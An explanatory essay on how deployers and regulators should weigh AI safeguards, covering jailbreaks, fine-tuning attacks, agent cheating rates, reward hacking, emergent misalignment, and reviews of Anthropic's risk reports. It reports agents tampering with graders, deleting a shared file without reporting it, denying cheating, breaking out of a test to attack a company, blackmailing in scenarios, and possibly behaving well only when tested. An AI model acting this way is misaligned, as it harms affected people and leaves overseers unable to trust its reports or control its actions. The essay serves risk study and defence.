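Treating a weak hosted model as having its base model's risk profile overstates the danger. A jailbreak can reduce the model's ability by a third, and an attacker would do better to download a stronger open-weight model than to use the jailbroken one. Testing the model without its safeguards is still useful, because if even a helpful-only version gives no meaningful uplift, the deployer hardly needs to know how well the refusals resist jailbreaks.

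A strong model whose safeguards have been bypassed works nearly as well as an unguarded one, at least for answering questions. Whether an unguarded model would help an attacker depends on the field. In cybersecurity it probably would, since Yu and colleagues' participants gained so much from a freely available model. In biology the evidence is mixed, and most of it comes from models more than a year old. OpenAI has since rated its GPT-5.6 models as able to give novices meaningful help towards making known biological threats, so the 2025 laboratory trial offers little reassurance to deployers of current models.

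Deployers of strong models therefore can't count on jailbroken answers being low-quality. They can claim that their safeguards reduce risk only to the extent that a working jailbreak takes time and skill. Open-weight models lack even this protection, because anyone can train the refusals away.

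## Does the same reasoning hold for harm that no one intends?

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of the closed environment of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. They were trying to get a good score, and no attacker had told them to target the company. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, published in August, describes a UK evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online.

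The evidence on fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks concerns people who try to bypass a model's safeguards. In an accident nobody does that, so the safety training is still in place when the harm happens. A deployer assessing the risk of accidents needs to know how the trained model tends to behave, and the base model is a poor guide to that.

### Why accidents depend on propensity

For misuse, a deployer has to consider the worst answer anyone could get. Accidents happen during ordinary work, so a deployer needs to know how often they happen and how much damage they cause. If an agent does N tasks, goes wrong on a share p of them, and causes average damage d each time, the expected damage is N × p × d.

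In a December 2026 comparison of current models, cheating rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%. Suppose a company's agent does 10,000 tasks a month and each bad shortcut costs $500 to fix. If the agent takes bad shortcuts at the lowest rate, the company pays $40,000 a month. At the highest rate, it pays $3.14 million. An agent might cheat less often on the company's own tasks than it did in the test.

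Capability still matters, because it limits d. An agent that can't break into a server won't do so by accident, and a skilled agent with wide permissions can do more damage with each mistake. But p depends mostly on propensity, which post-training can change a lot.

Post-training can also raise p, so the base model doesn't give an upper limit. If a model in reinforcement learning finds a way to pass an automatic check without doing the work, the training rewards that too, and the model may learn to look for shortcuts. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives examples from agents that use tools, such as skipping a verification step, inferring the answer from nearby data, or tampering with the functions that grade the work. A test of the base model would miss any habit of cheating that this training had created.

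### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan measures how well models resist jailbreaks and how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. To measure cheating, it runs each model through 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which the agent cheated. Faisal reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one example, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

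| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable public models and cheated least, so cheating doesn't simply rise with ability. The individual figures are uncertain enough that small differences between models mean little. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But uncertainty of that size can't explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

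These rates don't isolate the effect of post-training, because the models also differ in size and pretraining data, and Gray Swan tests finished releases rather than their base models. But a buyer who ignored behaviour would miss large differences between models. Results for one version also may not hold for the next, since Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5.

A model that rarely cheats may still be weak in other ways. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models cheated less.

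The instructions an agent receives can also change how often it cheats. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes tests of 22 models on 23 hacking challenges. When the instructions didn't mention cheating, 37.1% of passes involved it. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the test's infrastructure. A stern warning with a list of banned behaviours cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, and warnings made four models cheat more, so an instruction that works on one model may fail on its replacement.

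Deployers can't rely on asking the agent afterwards, either. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested five advanced models on cyber tasks in July 2026, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

### What better training did for Claude

Experiments that vary only the later training of a single model give better evidence that post-training makes the difference. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Teaching Claude Why* with Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model. They put it in fictional situations where it had a strong goal and could reach it unethically, such as by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It took the unethical option 22% of the time, averaged over three such tests.

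The researchers then trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a similar temptation. Surprisingly, the rate fell only to 15%. When they used examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. The AI behaved well in both sets of examples, so the reasoning seems to have made most of the difference.

Training on advice worked even better. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI helped them think it through. The AI had no tools and faced no temptation, yet this training brought the rate close to zero. It took about 3 million tokens, while training on examples that resembled the test took about 85 million to reach a similar result.

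Kutasov and colleagues trust the advice training more because it is so unlike the test. Training on test-like cases reduced misbehaviour in the test but not in separate automated audits, so it can hide a problem without fixing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this test-like training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5.

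This affects how much weight to give a perfect score. Anthropic's shorter post on the work, also called *Teaching Claude why*, reports that Opus 4 blackmailed up to 96% of the time, while every model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the same evaluation. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were trained on similar cases, which partly explains their scores. Anthropic didn't use those cases to train later models, so their scores are better evidence of a real change. Even then, Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover.

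Alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, still had this weakness in December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, quoted in *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026), calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment because smarter models work in settings increasingly unlike those they were trained in.

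### Training that makes behaviour worse

A small amount of bad training can affect much more than the task it covers. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, giving malicious advice and sometimes arguing that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The code was just as flawed, so the model had apparently responded to the bad intent that the original examples implied.

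Few companies would train a model on deliberately sabotaged code, but many might leave examples of minor cheating in their data. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports experiments that trained GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm. Successful cheating on tasks where it would do serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%. After training on tasks without oversight, successful cheating that required evading oversight also rose, from 23% to 50%. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so cheating may have spread more easily than it would in real work. But the effect was stronger in the larger model, which is worrying for more capable ones. Faisal reports that Anthropic research in August 2026 similarly found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

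Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a chat model's refusals, and Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, tested whether the same happens in agents. They trained three small open-weight models on harmless web-browsing and coding tasks. After the web training, Llama-3.1-8B completed 22% of ordinary web tasks, up from 2%, but it also carried out 62% of harmful ones, up from 24%. They also trained Gemini 2.0 Flash, a hosted model, on coding alone. It then carried out 78% of harmful coding tasks, up from 50%, and its refusal rate fell from 20% to 3%.

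Some of this increase probably comes from greater skill. An agent that can barely use a browser will fail at harmful tasks for the same reason it fails at harmless ones. After web training, Qwen2.5-7B refused 13% of harmful tasks, up from 3%, yet the share it carried out rose from 14% to 57%.

The study also measured obedience to harmful requests, which differs from misbehaviour that nobody asked for. It is most relevant to accidents in which a user mistakenly gives a dangerous instruction, such as to delete important system files, and the agent no longer objects. Hahm and colleagues restored some caution without retraining. When they made the Llama agent start every response with "I can't", it refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success on ordinary ones fell from 22% to 10%. Better opening words, found by an automated search, raised refusals sharply and reduced performance on ordinary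 tasks by only about 1.8%.

### What pretraining leaves behind

The base model still influences accidents somewhat, especially in situations that the later training didn't cover. Kutasov and colleagues think such a gap is the main reason the Claude 4 models blackmailed people in tests. Nearly all the models' safety training consisted of chats without tools. When they had to act as agents, they seem to have fallen back on what pretraining taught them about how AIs behave, much of it probably from science fiction.

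Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Safety training had apparently shaped the model's behavior as Claude more than its behavior as other AI characters. That should concern any company that puts its own brand name on someone else's model, though newer models may be less sensitive to the name. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

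In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of pretraining directly by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models differed only in their training text about AI, and for two of them this included artificial documents amounting to about 1% of the training data. The researchers told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 short scenarios. Each scenario offered a good action and a bad one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers held back the other 1,503 to test whether any effect would spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

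| Text about AI in pretraining | Bad choices, scenarios like those in the documents | Bad choices, held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would make the bad choice half the time, so the 45% figure suggests that the ordinary model had little preference either way, and the documents about well-behaved AI gave it a strong preference for the good choice. The drop to 6% on held-back scenarios suggests that it had learned more than the answers to particular questions. But these were small models choosing between two written options, and a model working as an agent may behave differently.

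Part of the effect lasted after Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training. When they then tested the models with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model made the bad choice 34% of the time on the first group of scenarios, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. A developer can get most of this benefit by adding the documents only in the last tenth of base-model training, which lowers average ability by no more than four percentage points.

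Testing the base models was still an unreliable way to judge the finished ones. The model trained on extra text about badly behaved AI was the worst of the four before post-training but did better than the ordinary model afterwards, so anyone choosing between those two by their base versions would have picked the wrong one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away when a model has already been trained on plenty of examples of it.

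### Testing the version that will run

To estimate the risk of accidents, a deployer should test the exact model version it plans to use, with the same instructions, name, tools and permissions, on the sort of work the agent will do. It should test again whenever one of these changes. A new model version, a round of fine-tuning or a rewritten system prompt can raise or lower the accident rate, and the deployer can't tell beforehand which.

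Like failed jailbreaks, clean test runs can't rule out rare problems. After 300 runs without an accident, the true rate could still be about 1%, or about 100 accidents a month for the company with 10,000 monthly tasks. For severe accidents, limiting what the agent can damage will usually do more good than another few hundred tests.

Testers should check the files an agent changed, the commands it ran and the systems it contacted, as well as its own account of the work. Written reasoning is becoming a weaker check. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

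An organisation that builds on a hosted model can do all this itself, without the weights or a helpful-only copy. It should also repeat the tests regularly, in case the provider has changed the service.

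## How should a risk assessment count safeguards?

An organisation can estimate a model's accident rate by testing the version it plans to run. Misuse is harder to assess because it requires estimating both what the model could do for an attacker without its safeguards and how many attackers would get past them. Most companies and regulators now treat these as separate steps.

### What current frameworks do

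Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, lists the capabilities that call for stronger protection. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. The threshold describes what a model can do, so a model that could give this help but refuses has still crossed it.

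Safeguards count at the next step, in the Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report must analyse "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations" for each type of threat and discuss how effective those mitigations are. For the weapons threshold above, the policy recommends that developers show their protections are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". The standard is higher for a model that could replace one of the few specialists able to develop new weapons of this kind. Even a well-funded team should be unlikely to jailbreak that model reliably or do catastrophic harm with its stolen weights. Both standards are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic expects to meet the first but doesn't guarantee it.

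*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out the safeguards required at each capability level. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put them in place in time. For future models, version 3.0, released in February 2026, replaced this with a requirement to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic made the change partly because it had found fixed lists of controls too rigid.

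A checklist is easy to audit, but a company can pass it with a classifier that is installed and works badly. An argument can take the classifier's performance into account, but somebody has to judge it, and at Anthropic that is normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The change also removed a firm promise. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objected that it had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that the risk was under control, and that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

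OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (revised April 2025) also starts with capability. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, and may release a model rated High only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) defines its critical levels by the danger a model may pose "absent mitigation measures". Once a model reaches one of these levels, the company needs a safety case for releasing it with the safeguards in place.

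The EU's Code of Practice covers versions with few or no safeguards, but it lets safeguards count towards the final decision. They must be robust against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, given how the company plans to release the model. Companies must also leave a safety margin in case their tests missed some of the model's capability or someone gets around the safeguards. In the United States, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology whose second draft came out in January 2025, advises developers to measure what a model could do for a malicious user, test whether the safeguards work, and deploy the model only if the remaining risk is acceptable.

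These five documents come closest to the tested-credit view, although they differ in how much testing they require. All of them let safeguards lower the final estimate, which the strict view doesn't allow. They also don't fit the as-shipped view, because refusals alone don't remove a dangerous capability from the assessment.

They are also written mainly for developers, so a company that builds on a hosted model has to rely on what its developer publishes.

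### Publishing both sets of results

Developers' publications have often covered only one of the two steps. Bowen and colleagues reviewed the safety information companies had released by early 2025 and found that few companies reported results both with and without safeguards.

| Developer and model | What the developer reported |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Results with and without safeguards, with scores |
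| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Capability of a "low-refusal" version, without saying how often it refused |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | Results for the finished model only; said that refusals had increased, but gave no rate |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | One sentence on chemical, biological and similar weapons, which did not specify the version tested |
| Alibaba, Qwen 2 and 2.5 | A basic test of the finished model |
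| DeepSeek, V3 and R1 | No safety evaluation |

Google had published nothing about what Gemini 1.5 could do without its refusals. This omission mattered particularly because customers could easily remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model. Outside testers, including the UK's AI institute, worked mostly with finished models, so they couldn't provide the missing information either.

To show why both results matter, Bowen and colleagues tested four then-current models. They had no versions without safeguards, so they estimated capability from about 400 multiple-choice questions on weapons-relevant chemistry that were harmless enough that the models rarely refused. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that an automatic grader classed as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), their shorter account of the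 work, gives the results.

| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 would have ranked equally on a capability test alone, as would o1 and Gemini on a refusal test alone. Bowen and colleagues set limits of 60% for accuracy and 20% for compliance, which they call arbitrary. Under those limits, GPT-4o needed better safeguards before any deployment, o1 might be acceptable as a hosted model with well-protected weights, and the other two might be safe even as open-weight models. If the accuracy limit were 80%, all four might be acceptable to deploy.

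The suggestion about open weights goes further than the evidence, because the scores come from finished models, and people with open weights could train a model further. GPT-4o's compliance rate could also be off by about 16 percentage points either way, because it was measured on 39 requests. The requests were direct ones, which even the easily jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused, so a low compliance rate like o1's doesn't by itself justify giving safeguards much credit. Bowen and colleagues recommend separately testing how well safeguards withstand attacks, which their demonstration didn't do.

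One objection to reporting both results is that a safety case needs only one good argument. If a model can't help make a weapon, it doesn't matter whether it refuses. That is correct for a single release, but Bowen and colleagues reply that companies also have to plan for the next model, which may be more capable and rely on the same safeguards. If a company doesn't test a model's refusals until it depends on them, it may not have time to fix them.

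Another objection is that making and testing unrestricted versions is itself dangerous. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend tight security. An incident in 2026 strengthened the objection. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access and without the cyber safeguards Anthropic uses on its general releases. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

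Another four incidents happened in tests run by one of Anthropic's partners, where a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) notes that running such tests without the release safeguards is standard. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for others and found none as serious. In all these cases the models could reach the internet, so the incidents are a reason to isolate the tests properly, but only a weak reason to stop testing without safeguards, since attackers will try to find out what the model can do anyway.

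Bowen and colleagues would accept companies publicly stating only whether a model crossed a set threshold, with the detailed methods and scores going confidentially to a government body. They also want such bodies to have access to versions of the model without safeguards. The UK institute's test of Mythos 5 shows that outsiders can now get some of that access, although switching off the cyber safeguards didn't necessarily make the model helpful-only.

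### Calculating the residual risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are counted. A simple calculation for misuse multiplies four numbers:

Expected successful attacks = attackers × share who get through × ability kept × added chance of success.

The first term is the number of people who try to use the model for a particular kind of attack in a year. The second is the share of them who get past the safeguards. The third, "ability kept", is what remains after the jailbreak tax, so a model that loses 10% of its ability under a jailbreak keeps 90%. The last is the uplift, defined here as the increase in one attacker's chance of success when they add the unguarded model to their other tools. The result therefore counts only successful attacks that would not have succeeded without the model.

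The numbers below are invented. Suppose that 200 people try in a year and that the model without safeguards raises each person's chance of success by one percentage point.

| Version | Share who get through | Ability kept | Expected added successes in a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded | 100% | 100% | 2 | 87% |
| Weakly guarded | 60% | 90% | 1.08 | 66% |
| Strongly guarded | 2% | 95% | 0.038 | 3.7% |

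The weak safeguards roughly halve the number of successful attacks. The strong ones cut it by a factor of about 53, even though people who get past them can use slightly more of the model's ability. Almost all the benefit comes from reducing the share of people who get through, so a developer would gain little by trying to make jailbroken answers worse.

The numbers in this formula depend on which of the three positions on safety training someone holds. Someone with the strict view sets the share and the ability kept at 100%, and always gets 2. Someone with the as-shipped view might use the rate at which the product answers direct requests as the share, and that could be close to zero. On the tested-credit view, the share has to come from tests in which skilled people tried to get past the safeguards. For an open-weight model, that share is close to 100% for anyone able to fine-tune it, so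 the tested-credit view gives almost the same answer as the strict one.

### How long a jailbreak stays open

The table assumes that the safeguards work equally well all year. Suppose instead that someone publishes a jailbreak for the strongly guarded model, which raises the share who get through from 2% to 80% until the developer fixes it. If attacks are spread evenly over the year and the fix takes 7 days, the expected number of successes is

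200 × 0.01 × 0.95 × (7/365 × 0.80 + 358/365 × 0.02) ≈ 0.066.

If the fix takes 90 days, the number is about 0.40. Each extra day the jailbreak stays open adds about 0.004, so nine or ten days double the risk for the whole year. With a 90-day fix, the product that tested as strongly guarded has more than a third of the risk of the weakly guarded one.

Attacks may not be spread evenly over time. If all 200 people waited for the jailbreak and used it before the fix, the expected number would be about 1.5, however quickly the developer then responded. A quick repair protects best against projects that need the model's help for months, because the attacker would lose access partway through. It does little against someone who needs one answer.

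Publication might also bring in people who wouldn't otherwise have tried. In the May 2025 revision of its policy, Anthropic similarly judged that large numbers of users were more likely to get an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak than through theft of the weights.

Safeguards can also stop working without an attack. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and revised its past rating for the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. In the invented example, a fault that left the strongly guarded model only weakly guarded for eleven months would raise the expected number from 0.038 to about 0.99. An assessor who took the share from a test of the intended safeguards would still report 0.038. The assessment therefore needs evidence that the safeguards work when they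 run and that they were running on the traffic they were supposed to cover.

### Severity and uncertain inputs

The calculation gives the expected number of successful attacks, which an assessor multiplies by the average damage per attack to get expected harm. If each attack did $10 million of damage, the strongly guarded model would cause $380,000 of expected damage a year, compared with $20 million for the unguarded one. If each did $100 billion, the strongly guarded model would still cause $3.8 billion a year. A safeguard that is good enough against ordinary fraud may be far from good enough against an attack that could start a pandemic, so assessors should do this calculation separately for each type of attack.

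Nobody knows most of the inputs well. Suppose the number of attackers might be anywhere from 50 to 800, the share who get through from 0.5% to 8%, and the added chance from 0.1% to 10%. If the model keeps 95% of its ability, the expected number of successes could be anywhere from 0.0002 to 6. The inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once, but a single figure such as 0.038 still looks much more precise than it is.

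The formula is more useful for comparing safeguards on the same model. If the safeguards don't change how many people try, the number of attackers and the added chance cancel out. That leaves only the share who get through and the ability kept, both of which developers can measure in tests. So an assessor may be fairly confident that one design cuts risk 20 times as much as another while having little idea how many attacks either would allow.

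Using a best guess for each input can also make the estimate too low. Suppose that after good test results, an assessor is 90% confident that the share is 2%, but sees a 10% chance that the testers missed an easy jailbreak and the real share is 80%. The average share is then 9.8%, and the expected number is 0.19, about five times the estimate based on the best guess. Most of that risk comes from the possibility that the test was wrong. More testing can reduce that risk, and so can a second safeguard that doesn't fail for the same reasons.

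Averages can also mislead, because the people who can get past safeguards may also be the ones who can use the answers. Suppose that 190 of the 200 attackers are novices and ten are experts. Among the novices, 1% get through, and the model adds half a percentage point to each one's chance of success. Among the experts, 21% get through, and the model adds 10.5 points. The averages are still 2% and one point, and the unguarded model still gives 2 expected successes. But the strongly guarded model now gives about 0.23, almost six times as many as before, and nearly all of them come from the experts. An assessor should calculate the risk for each group and then add the results.

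The capability tests used to estimate the added chance can also be wrong. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its page about the policy's history that some of its early evaluations left out basic ways of drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought this had probably not led it to underestimate its models by much.

An organisation that builds on a hosted model can use the same formula, taking the share from published attacks on the provider's service and setting the ability kept at 100% unless somebody has measured the loss. Its product may add very little risk if attackers could use the provider's service just as easily. The product adds more if it leaves out some of the provider's safeguards, or gives the model tools or private data that attackers couldn't get elsewhere.

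### A safety case for safeguards

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) turn this kind of calculation into a full argument in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They imagine a developer that hires red-teamers to get harmful help from its AI assistant and records how much effort they need. The developer uses these results in a model of how attackers respond to obstacles, to estimate how far the safeguards discourage misuse and how much risk remains. The developer then uses that estimate to argue that the risk is low.

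The main difference from the simple formula is that the share of attackers who get through depends on how much effort each is willing to make. Results such as the UK institute's six hours for GPT-5.5 are therefore more useful in this method than a success rate per attempt, because an assessor can compare them with the time different attackers might spend.

The developer also keeps updating its estimate after release. If new attacks bypass the safeguards with less effort than the first red team needed, the estimated risk rises and the developer can respond before much harm happens. With the simple formula, someone would have to notice the change and recalculate the risk.

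Writing the argument out like this also makes it easier to criticise. A reader who thinks the red-teamers were less skilled than real attackers can change that one input and see whether the conclusion still holds. But the method also needs estimates of how many people would attempt an attack, how persistent they would be and how much damage they could do, which red-teaming can't supply. The example is also hypothetical, so it shows how such an argument would fit together, but not that any real product is safe.

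### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk assessment that gave credit for safeguards. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part on misalignment, which covered the risk that models Anthropic relies on for its own work might sabotage that work in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. This risk involves no outside attackers, but the assessment still has to separate what the models can do from what stops them from doing it.

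Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the skills they would need to do serious harm unnoticed. Others concern propensity, such as the claim that a model is very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all its behaviour. Two more are that Anthropic's safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that the company knows about or that appears only in certain situations, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from hidden misalignment that affects everything a model does.

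Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples missing from the public version of the report made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

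This result fits the tested-credit view fairly well. Because the assessment treated capability and safeguards separately, METR could accept the conclusion while rejecting much of the support for it. A single verdict of "low risk" would have hidden that the conclusion depended mostly on one part of the argument. That dependence also affects whether the conclusion applies to later models. If the risk is low because a model can't do much harm, a more capable successor needs a new argument, even if its safeguards are identical and it behaves equally well.

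Anthropic's policy allows an early case about misalignment to "rely heavily on capability limitations" while the risk is only just plausible. Anthropic expects later cases to add evidence about monitoring, access restrictions and the models' propensities, but METR's criticism suggests that this evidence wasn't ready in August.

The review also raises a problem for the tested-credit view. A safeguard should get credit from a test only if the result would have been different had the safeguard been failing. This is often easy to check for jailbreaks, because testers either get the harmful answer or don't. But a misaligned model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its report, along with the possibility that its models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. So even the capability argument that METR found most convincing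 depends on the models having shown testers what they could do.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions during the publication process. The review criticizes Anthropic, which makes it easier to believe that the veto power had little effect, but METR still couldn't check the company's evidence independently.

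Anthropic gave METR more access for a later assessment of a different risk, that AI might speed up AI research dangerously, including a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the group again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's earlier review (2026) had found that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text. Outside reviewers can therefore find weaknesses even in an assessment whose overall conclusion they accept.

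The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies in general don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could clearly confirm or disprove. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control.

In most cases, Anthropic still decides for itself whether anyone outside the company must check how much credit it has given its own safeguards. Its policy requires a full external review only when the company concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also ask for one.

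## Should access depend on the model's full abilities or on its behaviour?

After assessing a model's risk, a company still has to decide who may use it and in what form. It may decide differently for different users, because safeguards that work on its own servers may be useless elsewhere. For each kind of access, the company can ask which safeguards would still work if the user tried to remove them.

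| Access decision | What a determined misuser could end up with | What to base the decision on |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the weights | The whole model, plus whatever further training adds | Full capability |
| Protecting the weights from theft | The same, if the theft succeeds | Full capability and the chance of theft |
| Selling fine-tuning | A private copy that doesn't refuse, still on the provider's servers | Full capability, less what tested answer filters block |
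| General hosted use | Whatever gets past all the safeguards | Full capability, less what tested safeguards prevent |
| Vetted use with fewer safeguards | Nearly the whole model in the fields where the provider lifts safeguards | Full capability in those fields, with credit for vetting and monitoring |
| Use inside the developer | The whole model, sometimes with weakened refusals and close to the company's own systems | Full capability when deciding how tightly to isolate it, behaviour when estimating how often it will go wrong |

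### Publishing or losing the weights

People who download a model get none of the developer's classifiers or account controls, and they can train the refusals away. In a November report on Chinese AI models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China put the cost of removing the safeguards from the developer Zhipu's newest model at a few thousand dollars of computing. An American AI company had reported in September that this model could build complete cyber exploits by itself about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release.

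A developer can't take published weights back, either. In the earlier invented case of 200 attackers a year, the unguarded model adds about two successful attacks. Published weights would go on adding about two a year for as long as the model stayed useful, even if the developer realised after a month that it had misjudged the danger. The developer could withdraw a hosted model at that point, so the expected number of added attacks would be about 0.17, even with no working safeguards.

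The developer of a published model also cannot track its copies. The chairmen of the two House committees point out that people can download a model once, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The decision to publish a model should therefore depend on its full abilities, with some margin for better tools and training methods that appear later.

Few developers seem to test to that standard. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four ways of evaluating open-weight models that account for their particular risks. Of the 37 model families it reviews, released from 2025 to April 2026, one met all four criteria and most met none. Government review may not fill the gap in the United States. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) objects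 that the government's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) defends open release partly on the grounds that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. That may well be true for a company running its own copy, which it can cut off from the internet and monitor closely. But these precautions don't affect what other people do with their copies.

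Someone who steals a model's weights gets everything a downloader gets, so the risk from theft should also be judged by the model's full abilities. The main difference is that theft may never happen. Weak security around a very capable model can still be worse than publishing a harmless one, and people able to steal weights are probably better equipped than most to use them.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. The company now has to plan for its own models escaping as well as for intruders stealing them. Neither precaution depends on the model refusing requests.

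A rival can also copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means collecting huge numbers of its answers and training another model on them. The House committees cite federal investigations that found major Chinese developers doing this to American models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. The distilled model may have only some of the original's abilities, but the rival decides what safeguards it gets.

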